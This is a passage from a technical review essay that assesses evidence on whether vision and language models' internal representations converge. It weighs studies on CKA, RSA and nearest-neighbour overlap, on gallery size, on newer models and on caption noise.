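Their evidence on distances is weaker than their evidence on neighbours. They used a version of CKA that replaces the inner product of two vectors with the kernel exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between them. A small bandwidth σ makes only close pairs count. At σ = 0.1, calibrated similarity fell to about zero, and most model pairs were indistinguishable from chance. But this bandwidth is probably too narrow to detect anything. Koepke and colleagues report that in DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in this gallery is 0.80. For vectors of length 1, this means D² = 0.4 and a kernel value of e^(−20),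 or about two billionths. Even the closest images would count as unrelated, however well the models agreed. At σ = 0.5, where close images do count, similarity was above chance. It rose with model size, then levelled off and declined slightly for the largest models.

### Membership and distance

A September 2026 study by You and colleagues tested distances more directly. They objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items belong together, while CKA is global and compares numerical values. Either difference could explain why CKA showed no trend.

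They therefore built a global score that ignores the exact distances between items. For each model, they took the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the earlier example of six pictures on a line, both trees run from cat to dog, horse, cart, car and lorry, so the score is 1, although the neighbour overlap is only 0.67.

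On the same 204 pairs, calibrated tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97. You et al. conclude that the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, tree overlap, their global score, is partly local. When all distances differ, the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. The close match with neighbour overlap is therefore unsurprising. You et al. also note that individual links may join nearby items.

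Their second experiment keeps the shared neighbours fixed and adds a demand that the distances match. A neighbour j that both models list for item i no longer counts as 1, but as

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D^A_{ij} - \log D^B_{ij}|}{t}\right),$$

where each model's distances are first divided by their 90th percentile. Smaller values of t are stricter. If two models differ by 10 per cent on a distance, the neighbour counts as 0.91 at t = 1, as 0.39 at t = 0.1 and as almost nothing at t = 0.01.

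Average neighbour overlap fell to 86 per cent of its original value at t = 1, 39 per cent at t = 0.1 and 6 per cent at t = 0.01. The tree score fell almost as fast. The formula produces a decline whenever the distances differ at all, but the size of the decline indicates how much they differ. If every shared neighbour were off by the same proportion, the fall to 86 per cent would imply a mismatch of about 17 per cent, and the fall to 39 per cent a mismatch of about 10 per cent. The models' distances are therefore fairly close, but far from identical.

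The capability trend also flattened as t shrank. To measure it, You and colleagues used rank correlations within model families, which do not weaken merely because every score shrinks by the same factor. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models. This supports the claim by Gröger and colleagues that agreement on neighbours grows faster than agreement on distances, and it does not rely on the very narrow kernel.

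### What happens in a larger gallery

All these experiments used about a thousand items. In a set that small, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only three photos of cars, they will probably be neighbours in any competent model, because nothing closer is available. With thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make.

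Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 image-caption pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger galleries, up to a million items from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. With DINOv2 and a language model from the OpenLLaMA family, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap between their single nearest neighbours (k = 1) fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The remaining overlap at k = 10 is still above chance, which is below one in a million in the largest gallery. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicate images that the researchers' filter had missed.

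A score might fall only because neighbours are harder to match in a larger gallery, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models within a single modality. As the gallery grew to a million items, overlap at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models. Overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP, which come from different families, was lower but also fairly stable. Overlap in these pairs fell by a factor of two at most, while the cross-modal overlap at k = 1 fell by a factor of 50. Neither choosing new layers for each gallery size nor switching to other models prevented the cross-modal drop.

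The overlap stayed stable when k grew with the gallery, at k = n/100, because the nearest one per cent of a gallery covers about the same region of the representation however densely the items fill it. Ten neighbours are about one per cent of 1,024 items but only 0.001 per cent of a million. The fraction k/n therefore sets the scale of the comparison, and keeping k at 10 while enlarging the gallery makes that scale finer.

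The capability trend also depends on this resolution. With a million items and k = 10, the differences between language models narrowed and the trend disappeared. At k = n/100, or 10,000 neighbours, the trend returned and largely matched the original. However, scores close to zero leave little room for differences, so a trend that shrank in proportion to the scores would be hard to see on an ordinary plot, even if better models still shared relatively more neighbours.

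Koepke and colleagues use this finding to argue against the Aristotelian hypothesis. They say the "local" agreement that survives calibration is coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 mostly reflect broad categories. In their view, the neighbour overlap that survived and the CKA trend that vanished both reflect the same coarse agreement.

The first half of this argument is convincing. Measurements at a resolution of one per cent don't show that models converge on fine distinctions, and at a much finer resolution the cross-modal agreement nearly vanishes. The second half doesn't explain why calibration removed one trend and left the other, when both came from the same models and items. The distinction that You and colleagues draw between membership and distance explains this better. But they used the same 1,024 items, so their experiments don't settle the objection about resolution.

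Gröger and colleagues found that, within the small gallery, the trend was clearest at k = 10, or about one per cent of the items. At k = 100, or about ten per cent, the trend was weak and raw scores levelled off among the larger models, so a coarser comparison does not always show a stronger trend. The trend was not visible at 0.001 per cent, but these experiments don't show where between one per cent and 0.001 per cent it fades.

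### Close and distant sentences in language models

For pairs of language models, Wu and Khosla varied the resolution while keeping the formula the same. Their neighbourhood-weighted RSA first ranks all pairs of sentences by distance in each model. It then correlates the two sets of ranks, with a weight W_ij for each pair:

$$\text{NW-RSA} = \frac{\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2\;\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}},$$

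where ũ and ṽ are the ranks in the two models minus their weighted averages. In the main version, a pair has weight 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When k includes all the other sentences, the formula becomes ordinary RSA.

With 10,000 web sentences, the score rose from 0.10 at k = 50 to 0.31 at k = 2,000, still well below the 0.53 for ordinary RSA.

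The gap between 0.10 and 0.53 probably exaggerates how much worse the models agree locally, because the two scores have different chance levels. If two models were unrelated, about half of the selected pairs would be close together in the first model and at any distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. Pairs far apart in one model would therefore tend to be close together in the other, giving a correlation of about −0.6 in the idealised case. Unrelated models score about 0 on ordinary RSA. A local score of 0.10 is therefore well above chance. The choice of models and texts probably matters too. Wu and Khosla included small and older models such as BERT and always used the second-to-last layer. Koepke and colleagues found much closer agreement, even on fine distinctions, between large language models that read image captions.

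Wu and Khosla compared resolutions within fixed pairs of models, so their figures of 0.10 and 0.53 are levels of similarity and, as they point out, do not show a trend with scale. Gröger and colleagues studied how similarity changes from weaker to stronger models. The two findings do not conflict, because local similarity can be low and rising while global similarity is high and flat.

### Separate curves for separate measures

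How similarity changes with capability depends on the score used and, for neighbour overlap, on the number of nearest neighbours compared (k). Suppose, as an invented example, that a million items fall into 100 equal categories, and that two models both place every item closer to all 9,999 others in its category than to anything else. At k = 9,999, or about one per cent of the items, their overlap is exactly 1, regardless of how they arrange the items within each category. At k = 10, it is about 0.001 if those arrangements are unrelated and 1 if they are the same. Among models that all group the items this way, overlap at k = 10 could therefore rise or fall between these values as capability grows, while overlap at k = 9,999 stays at 1.

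Gröger and colleagues note that if two representations match in their full geometry, they must also have the same neighbours, but having the same neighbours does not guarantee the same geometry. Short of a perfect match, either kind of agreement can occur with almost none of the other. In a simulation by Wu and Khosla, two representations that arranged the items within each class identically but placed the classes differently scored 1.00 locally and 0.14 globally. When the classes matched but the items within them did not, the scores were −0.16 locally and 0.93 globally.

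One measure can level off while another rises, and a rise in one measure is weak evidence that representations are becoming identical. Identical representations would score the maximum of 1 on every measure at every resolution, so a lasting ceiling below 1 on any measure would rule out identity. The 2024 trend and Koepke and colleagues' later test of newer language models both use ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about one per cent, so a forecast based on them applies to broad groupings rather than to fine distinctions.

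## Whether similarity has stopped rising in newer models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues fitted a straight line relating a language model's capability to how much its nearest neighbours overlap with a vision model's. On most measures of capability, the line fails to predict the overlap for models released since then, but researchers disagree about whether similarity has stopped rising.

### Predicting newer models from the 2024 trend

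Koepke and colleagues ran the check on 55 language models. Nineteen come from the 2024 study, and the other 36 range from Llama 2 to 2025 releases such as Qwen3, OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The researchers measured each model's overlap with DINOv2 in the original setting, with ten neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. They fitted a straight line to the 19 older models, with a benchmark score on the horizontal axis, and used it to predict the overlap of the 36 newer ones. To judge the predictions, they computed

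$$R^2_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2},$$

where a_i is a newer model's measured overlap, â_i is the line's prediction for it and ā is the newer models' average overlap. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average for every model gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value. The average is a demanding rival, since nobody could have known it before measuring the newer models.

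The table gives results for six capability axes, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2. The first column of numbers shows how well the line fits the 19 models it is based on.

| Capability axis | 19 older models | 36 newer models | 25 newer base models | 20 newer post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
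| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

The old trend partly continues on Wikitext, which measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia text and is close to the capability measure in the 2024 study, and on HellaSwag, which tests everyday inference. The other four benchmarks cover science (ARC), general knowledge (MMLU), logical reasoning (LogiQA2) and school mathematics (GSM8K). On these, the old trend line predicts the newer models' similarity scores less accurately than the average of those scores would. Its typical error is about 1.3 to 1.7 times the scores' standard deviation.

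Developers have post-trained many of the newer models, training them further to follow instructions or to reason at length. This might have moved their representations away from those of vision models, so Koepke and colleagues repeated the test separately on post-trained models and on base models, which have only learned to predict text. They added some models to fill both groups. The line fails for both groups on all six axes, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

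Post-training may still be part of the explanation. Koepke and colleagues write that the gap between the two groups has no consistent sign, but in their table the post-trained models have a lower R² on every axis. These values are hard to compare, though, because R² measures errors relative to the spread of scores within a group. A group whose scores lie close together therefore gets a lower R² for the same errors. This is probably also why R² on HellaSwag is 0.30 for the mixed set but negative for each group separately.

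With calibrated RSA and CKA in place of neighbour overlap, R² is negative on all six axes, including Wikitext (−0.07 for RSA and −0.31 for CKA). The CKA result adds little, because CKA hardly followed capability among the older models either. RSA did follow capability among those models, with the line explaining 69 per cent of its variation on the Wikitext axis, but that trend does not hold for the newer models.

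### What a negative R² leaves open

A negative R² shows that the old line fails, but not how. Suppose four newer models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent on a benchmark, and the old line predicts overlaps of 0.16, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 for them. The table gives four invented outcomes.

| What similarity does | Measured overlaps | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as fast as before, from a lower level | 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 | −2.2 |
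| Shows no slope | 0.15, 0.19, 0.19, 0.15 | −2.3 |
| Falls | 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 | −3.8 |
| Rises twice as fast | 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30 | −0.5 |

The value is nearly the same whether the slope is unchanged or zero, and it is negative even when similarity rises faster. Claiming a plateau therefore requires evidence about the slope among the newer models themselves.

Koepke and colleagues have some evidence that similarity has stopped rising. Newer models that beat Llama 3 70B, the strongest model in the 2024 set, show no higher overlap with DINOv2. The researchers also drew smoothed curves, which do not assume a straight line, through the results for all 55 models. These curves flatten over the newer models' range on every benchmark. They report the curves for RSA and CKA but not for neighbour overlap, the score that showed the clearest rise in 2024. In the first version of the paper,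 from April 2026, they wrote that the trend "does not hold for newer models". In the latest version they write that it "saturates", a stronger claim because it describes the shape of the new curve.

The lines fitted to the older models explain at least 70 per cent of those models' variation on Wikitext, HellaSwag and ARC, but less than half on the other three axes. The line for GSM8K fits worst and also predicts the newer models worst. The predictions on the reasoning tests may therefore fail partly because the lines were a poor fit to the older models. ARC is the most informative case, because its line fits the older models well and still fails on the newer ones.

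Pooling the model families may also hide a rise in similarity within each one. With better training, a small new model can match a much larger old one on a benchmark, and it will fall below the older models' trend line if similarity depends more on size than on the ability the benchmark measures. The 36 newer models include some with as few as 270 million parameters, so this effect could be large.

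*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports the overlap between three Qwen2.5 models and DINOv2 on the same 1,024 images and captions. The overlap was 0.125 for the model with 3 billion parameters, 0.118 for 7 billion and 0.154 for 72 billion. Three models can't establish a trend, especially when the 7-billion model scores below the 3-billion one. But the largest model scores well above the other two, which would be unexpected if size had stopped mattering at a few billion parameters.

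### Better captions

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue that the trend continues in newer models when the captions describe the images well. They compared 21 generative language models from the BLOOMZ, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They kept the ten neighbours and the 1,024 pairs but added CC3M, a collection with short captions written by a model, and DOCCI, which has long, detailed descriptions written by people.

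| Captions | Capability axis | Correlation with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | MMLU | 0.46 |
| CC3M | MMLU | 0.26 (not significant) |
| DOCCI, full length | MMLU | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth | MMLU | 0.59 |
| DOCCI, full length | ARC | 0.73 |
| DOCCI, full length | GSM8K | not significant |

Calibration leaves the full-length results for MMLU and ARC unchanged. To test whether caption length was responsible, the researchers used a language model to cut each DOCCI caption to about a tenth of its length, dropping secondary details. The correlation with MMLU fell only slightly, so long captions are not essential. The researchers conclude that captions need to be clean and visually informative.

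The CC3M result fits this conclusion poorly. A model wrote those captions to describe the pictures, so they should contain more visual information than Wikipedia captions, which often just name a place, yet they gave the weakest correlation. The differences between collections are also uncertain because there are only 21 models. By the standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.32 to 0.85 for full DOCCI captions and from 0.03 to 0.74 for Wikipedia captions. A paired test could compare the two more precisely, since both use the same models, but Herbst and colleagues do not report one.

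A larger problem is that a correlation over all the models is a poor measure of the trend among the strongest ones. If similarity across 21 models spaced evenly by capability rises steadily up to the eleventh and then stays flat, the correlation over all 21 is still 0.89. If it rises up to the fifteenth and then falls at the same rate over the last six, the correlation is 0.81. Both values are higher than any that Herbst and colleagues found, so their results are compatible with a plateau or even a decline among the most capable models.

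The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Koepke and colleagues asked whether a line fitted to older models predicts newer ones, while Herbst and colleagues asked whether weaker and stronger models differ overall. The 19 older models alone show a correlation of about 0.66 (R² = 0.43) between MMLU scores and overlap on Wikipedia captions. Finding the same correlation on DOCCI with a mix of older and newer models does not show that overlap is still rising among the newer ones. Neither group reports the test needed to settle this, which is to fit the line to older models on DOCCI captions and check it against newer ones.

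### Why the rise might have flattened

If the flattening is real, poor captions could be one cause, since they limit how well any language model can match a vision model. But similarity still rose among older models tested on the same captions, so captions could explain the flattening only if the newer models are close to that limit.

The captions and the vision model don't seem to be what limits the language models' scores. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with only 109 million parameters that reaches an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia captions. The best language model they tested, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, reaches 0.154 with the same captions and vision model.

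The encoder was trained to assign similar vectors to different descriptions of the same web image, while a language model is trained to predict the next word. This difference in objective seems to matter a great deal. With 21.6 million training samples, an encoder of this kind scored 0.109, about the same as a next-word model that had seen 900 million samples from the same corpus. But a captioning model that could see the images had written two of the three descriptions of each image, so the encoder learned partly from visual information. The encoder's score shows that higher scores than the language models' are possible, but not that larger language models will reach them.

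The same result weakens a second explanation, that DINOv2 keeps the scores low because it stays fixed while the language models improve. Koepke and colleagues also found the flattening with all four sizes of DINOv2. However, these four share one training method, and Huh and colleagues had found higher overlaps with better vision models. Similarity could still rise if vision and language models improved together, but this test can't show whether it would. Koepke and colleagues also found that similarity rose slightly with language ability for captioned videos but not for sound recordings, whose captions are very short.

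Benchmarks that have become too easy make any remaining rise in similarity look steeper, so they can't explain the flattening. They might, however, hide a plateau on HellaSwag, where the old trend seems partly to continue. The Wikitext result is harder to dismiss this way because its axis measures prediction error, which has no maximum score that models reach by answering every question correctly.

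The remaining possibility is that newer models have improved mainly at skills that have little to do with images. Training a model on more mathematics raises its GSM8K score, which moves it to the right on the plot. But skill at school mathematics doesn't help it place a caption about a lighthouse near one about a harbour, so its overlap with a vision model need not change. Many such models would produce a flat curve even though none of them had reached a limit on similarity.

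This explanation fits the pattern across benchmarks better than the others. The old trend predicts the 36 newer models worst on GSM8K and best on Wikitext, and Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation for GSM8K. They suggest that MMLU and ARC depend on factual knowledge that vision models may represent in a similar way. But the old trend also fails on MMLU and ARC, though less badly than on GSM8K, so unrelated skills probably don't explain all of the flattening.

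If the explanation is largely right, a forecast needs to specify the kind of capability. If future models improve mostly in mathematics and programming, their similarity to vision models could stay flat as those skills increase, yet still rise with how well the models predict ordinary text.

### Similarity between language models

When two language models are compared, both read the same text, so captions and vision models can't limit their similarity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared 23 base models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. It used only the 207 pairs of models from different families, because models in one family share training data and methods.

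Their main subject is not representations as defined at the start but the effect of internal activations on a model's output. For each of 1,456 common English words, they computed the direction in which a small change to the activations at a given layer most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. In symbols,

$$v_t = J^{\top} u_t,$$

where u_t is the vector the model uses to score word t at its output, and J is the average effect of small changes at the chosen layer on the final layer. Two models count as similar if they arrange these directions in similar ways. For example, the directions for "dog" and "puppy" might lie close together in both. The researchers also compared ordinary activations, averaged over text snippets that end in each word.

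To estimate the effect of size, they fitted

$$s_{ij} = c_{F(i)F(j)} + \gamma\,\frac{\log_{10}N_i + \log_{10}N_j}{2} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where s_ij is the similarity of models i and j, N is the number of parameters and ε_ij is the remaining error. The constant c is different for every pair of families, so differences between families can't pass for an effect of size. The slope γ is the gain when both models become ten times larger. For the intervals, Murphy and Brostow resampled whole models.

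In the late layers, the slope for output directions was 0.052 (95 per cent interval 0.022 to 0.087) under a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, and 0.068 (0.042 to 0.101) under neighbour overlap with k = 10, rescaled so that chance gives zero. For ordinary activations with extreme values clipped, the interval for the overlap slope was 0.006 to 0.113. Larger language models are therefore more similar to one another on all three measurements, but for ordinary activations, which are what "representations" usually means, the true slope could be close to zero.

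The shape of the rise again depends on the score used to measure similarity. Under CKA, most of the rise occurs below about one billion parameters, and similarity levels off among larger models. CKA averages 0.78 in late layers, so the plateau isn't simply due to scores reaching the maximum of 1. Murphy and Brostow found that neighbour overlap rises within every model family, but they report one slope for the whole range, which can't show whether the rise slows among the largest models.

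The study also does not show whether newer language models are more similar than older ones of the same size, because the separate constants remove that difference from the slope. The levels show no sign of rising steadily from one generation to the next, since Gemma 3, one of the more recent families, scores lower than every other family under CKA at all sizes.

On some inputs, language models have little room left to become more similar. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of photographs, RSA between models from different families was 0.94 to 0.98, even among captions of the same kind of object. A flat trend at that level would only mean that the inputs are too easy to reveal differences between the models. Wu and Khosla found an average RSA of 0.53 on ordinary web text, which leaves much more room, but they did not measure how RSA changes with model size.

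Murphy and Brostow also found one decline, between vision and language models. They added a simple classifier to 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 models and compared the resulting output directions with those of the language models. Overlap fell by 0.022 for each tenfold increase in the vision model's size, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.046. But the trained vision models averaged only 0.140, while the same networks with randomly reset layers reached 0.174. The score therefore seems to depend little on what these models had learned, and the decline is weak evidence that similarity has begun to fall.

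### How far the tested models reach

None of these studies includes a language model close to the strongest of late 2026.

| Study | Largest language model | Newest families |
|---|---|---|
| Koepke and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | GPT-OSS, Qwen3, OLMo-3 (2025) |
| Herbst and colleagues | probably below 70 billion | Qwen3 (2025) |
| Murphy and Brostow | 32 billion | Qwen3, Gemma 3 (2025) |
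| Balestriero and LeCun | 72 billion | Qwen3 (2025) |

The entry for Herbst and colleagues is an inference. They report that all their experiments fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision.

The newest families tested are about a year old or more, and they are further behind today's strongest models than their age suggests, because the tested versions were not the strongest available even when they came out. Koepke and colleagues used the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, although OpenAI had also released one with about 120 billion. They also used smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with at most 70 billion parameters, rather than R1 itself, which has 671 billion.

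Outside researchers could close part of this gap with more computing power, since anyone can download the larger versions and record their activations. Only the developers of the leading closed models can measure how similar those models' representations are, because they sell access to the outputs but keep the activations private. They would also need harder tests of capability, because the strongest models now score so close to the maximum on MMLU and GSM8K that these tests barely distinguish them.

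## Whether similarity has a ceiling below identity

If similarity between vision and language models has flattened, four things could be limiting it. Different people may caption the same photograph differently, which adds noise to the test. Captions may lack information that pictures contain. Two models may have the same information but organise it differently. Two training runs of a single design may also end with different representations. Better measurement would remove the noise without any change to the models, but the other three causes would keep the representations themselves different.

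### Noise in the captions

If five people caption a photo of a kitchen, one may mention the woman at the stove and another the copper pans. A language model's vector for a single caption therefore reflects both the scene and the writer's choices. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates the two by writing the vector for the j-th caption of scene s as

$$h^{(j)} = \mu(s) + \varepsilon^{(j)},$$

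where μ(s) is the average vector over all the captions people might write for that scene and ε is one caption's deviation from it. Let B be the covariance of μ across scenes and W the average covariance of the deviations. If deviations on the image side and the text side are unrelated, they leave the numerator of CKA unchanged and enlarge its denominator. The observed score is then a product:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \text{CKA}^{*} \times A_{\text{image}} \times A_{\text{text}}, \qquad A = \frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B + W/r\rVert_F}.$$

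CKA*, the corrected score, is the similarity of the average vectors. A, the reliability of one side, lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the number of averaged captions, r, grows.

Suppose the corrected score is 0.65, a single caption has a reliability of 0.5, and the image side has a reliability of 1 because each scene has only one image file. The observed score is then 0.65 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.325, half of what it would be without noise. Averaging five captions raises the text reliability to between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on whether captions vary along the same directions as scenes do. The observed score rises to between 0.54 and 0.61, although neither model has changed.

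Two captions per scene are enough to estimate the reliability. They share μ(s) but not their deviations from it, so their covariance across scenes gives B.

Kutlu applied this to the vision model DINOv2 and 16 language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The inputs were 3,200 photographs from the COCO collection, each with at least five human captions, and 5,000 short video clips, each with 20 captions. The models' width inflates ordinary CKA but should not inflate these estimates, because they correct for the finite number of inputs. The table gives the range for the eleven models outside the BLOOM family.

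| | COCO photographs | Video clips |
|---|---|---|
| One caption | 0.27–0.52 | 0.10–0.27 |
| All captions averaged | 0.55–0.62 | 0.38–0.52 |
| Corrected | 0.64–0.67 | 0.44–0.56 |

On the photographs, the correction removes most of the differences between models. With single captions, MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, scores 0.517 and Pythia-6.9B scores 0.407. But MiniLM's reliability is 0.796 and Pythia's is 0.606, so their corrected scores are 0.650 and 0.672. MiniLM scored higher before the correction because its developers trained it to give similar vectors to differently worded captions.

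The five BLOOM models still score lower after correction, at 0.47 to 0.55 on photographs and 0.14 to 0.42 on video. The choice of layer explains part of the gap. On a separate set of images, the largest BLOOM model had a corrected score of 0.556 at the layer Kutlu used and 0.650 four layers earlier.

Noise also lowers nearest-neighbour overlap, the score used to measure the 2024 trend. For Pythia-6.9B with ten neighbours, averaging five captions raised the overlap on COCO from 0.118 to 0.211, and averaging 20 captions raised it on video from 0.038 to 0.154. The product formula applies only to CKA, so it can't correct the overlap scores. Still, Huh and colleagues reported 0.16 with one caption per image, and the same models would probably score much higher with several.

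Kutlu fixed the hypotheses and pass criteria before the main runs, though without an independent timestamp. The results were mixed.

| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| COCO: two captions predict the score for three to five averaged captions within 0.03 | Not passed |
| COCO: the gap to the closest vision model of another family exceeds 0.05, or is equivalent to zero within that margin | Inconclusive |
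| COCO: single-caption scores rise with size in at least two of three families | Met |
| Video: two captions predict the score for 6, 12 and 18 averaged captions within 0.03 | Passed |
| Video: MiniLM beats the three 7-billion-parameter models with single captions | Passed |
| Video: averaging narrows the difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 | Reversed |
| Video: as Pythia models grow, single-caption scores fall and corrected scores rise | First half only |

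The test on COCO failed narrowly. The average errors were between 0.009 and 0.014, but the 95 per cent intervals for four and five captions reached 0.034 and 0.035, which was over the limit. Kutlu made the predictions on one half of the images and checked them on the other, which added sampling error. On video, where both steps used the same clips, the average error was at most 0.004. The corrected scores are therefore better supported for video than for photographs. But even the successful video test reached only 18 captions, and the corrected score extrapolates to infinitely many.

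Dividing by a low reliability can also produce meaningless results. In an early layer of the smallest Pythia model, the observed CKA was 0.004 and the corrected one 0.919, because the layer barely reacted to what two captions of a scene had in common. Trends can mislead in a similar way. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes training encoders of brain recordings to be more alike across people. Their RSA fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the difference between it and its estimated ceiling shrank by 0.057 because the ceiling fell faster. A rising corrected score is therefore convincing only if the observed score and the reliability are shown beside it, especially since the reliability of the Pythia models falls as they grow.

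Noise explains much of the gap between the observed scores and 1, but a score of 0.67 after correcting for noise is still 0.33 below 1.

### Information that one modality lacks

Averaging captions can't restore details that no caption mentions. If nobody describes the pattern on the kitchen tiles, μ(s) omits it too. The corrected score therefore compares a picture with what people typically write about it, which is less than the picture contains.

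Huh and colleagues anticipated this limit. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They conjecture that when the inputs carry too little information, the information they share and each model's capacity cap how similar the representations can become. In a first test, they used a language model to shorten very detailed image captions to varying degrees. The more detail the captions kept, the more language models' representations of them overlapped with vision models' representations of the images.

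A small calculation shows how such a cap works. Suppose that two representations have s dimensions in common, and that the first has p₁ private dimensions and the second p₂. Let all dimensions be uncorrelated with variance 1, apart from the shared ones, which match exactly. The table of covariances between the two representations then contains s ones and otherwise zeros, so its squared entries add up to s. The first representation's own covariance table has s + p₁ ones on its diagonal, so the square root of its sum of squares is √(s + p₁). The same holds for the second, and CKA is

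$$\text{CKA} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{(s+p_1)(s+p_2)}}.$$

If two representations share 60 dimensions and each has 40 private ones, their CKA is 60/100 = 0.6. If the second has only the 60 shared dimensions, CKA is 0.77. Making the models larger would not raise these values as long as both models keep all their dimensions.

The cap also depends on how much the shared dimensions vary and on whether the models keep their private dimensions. With the same 60 shared dimensions, CKA rises to 0.93 if each has a variance of 3 instead of 1, and drops to 0.14 if each has a variance of one third, because CKA weights dimensions by the square of their variance. The score reaches 1 if both models discard their private dimensions. Huh and colleagues note that CLIP is explicitly trained to keep only the information that images and captions share, yet still does very well on many purely visual tasks. Missing information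 therefore prevents identical representations only if something leads the models to keep information that is private to their own data.

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, studied that condition with artificial data. Each example had two inputs, which shared some features and also had some of their own. The label depended on a fixed number of features, and the researchers varied how many of these were found in only one input. To imitate the difference between text and images, they also transformed the second input in a way that changed its form without losing information. They then trained a separate network on each input to predict the label and compared the networks' representations with CKA.

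The highest CKA any pair reached fell as more of the relevant features became private. Making the second network deeper raised the similarity when most features were shared, but hardly raised it when many were private, even though depth kept improving the networks' accuracy in both cases. With only shared features, more accurate networks were also more similar. As private features were added, the typical correlation between accuracy and similarity fell towards zero, and in some cases it turned negative.

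In this design, the label determines how many private features matter. The result therefore reflects both what training rewards a network for keeping and what its input contains. It suggests that two companies' models could keep different representations because their tasks use different parts of the data, even if the data overlap a great deal.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. The correlations between similarity and accuracy were 0.94 and 0.97 for pictures of digits paired with recordings of the spoken digits, where both inputs identify the same digit. They ranged from −0.38 to 0.53 for four collections of videos labelled for sentiment, humour or sarcasm, where words, voice and face each provide information the others lack.

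They also repeated the 2024 comparison of language models with DINOv2 after deleting random characters from the captions and replacing random pixels with noise. With 5 per cent of the input damaged, better language models still had higher overlap with DINOv2. At 25 and 45 per cent, the relationship disappeared. This part of the evidence is weaker because random damage removes information without adding any that is unique to either modality. It also produces misspelt text, which language models may handle badly for reasons other than the lost information.

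### Different organisation of the same information

If captions lower the similarity score by leaving out details of the image, more detailed captions should raise it until they leave out little. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They had Google's Gemini write captions of increasing length, up to 500 words, and compared twelve language models with the vision model DINOv2. They calibrated all scores against shuffled captions.

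Longer captions raised similarity at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. By then, cross-modal similarity was 83 to 92 per cent of the similarity between pairs of vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images from the 2024 study, lengthening the new captions raised CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 and RSA from 0.48 to 0.64, and both levelled off at about 250 words. Pairs of language models scored 0.92 to 0.99 in RSA on the same captions. Koepke and colleagues conclude that each modality organises fine detail in its own way.

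A test of where the agreement lies kept only the directions along which each representation varies most. With the top three directions, the RSA between DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model was 0.75. Adding all the others lowered it to 0.55 but changed CKA by only 0.01. Much of this contrast arises because the top three directions carry 80 per cent of the weight in CKA, which is therefore largely unaffected by disagreement in the rest.

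Koepke and colleagues argue that the remaining directions are not just noise, because each model's partial ordering of the images gets closer to its full ordering as they add more directions. But this would happen even if the extra directions were random, since the partial representation eventually becomes the full one. Their comparison within each modality is better evidence. When they added the same directions, RSA fell by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models. Noise specific to each model would have lowered those scores too.

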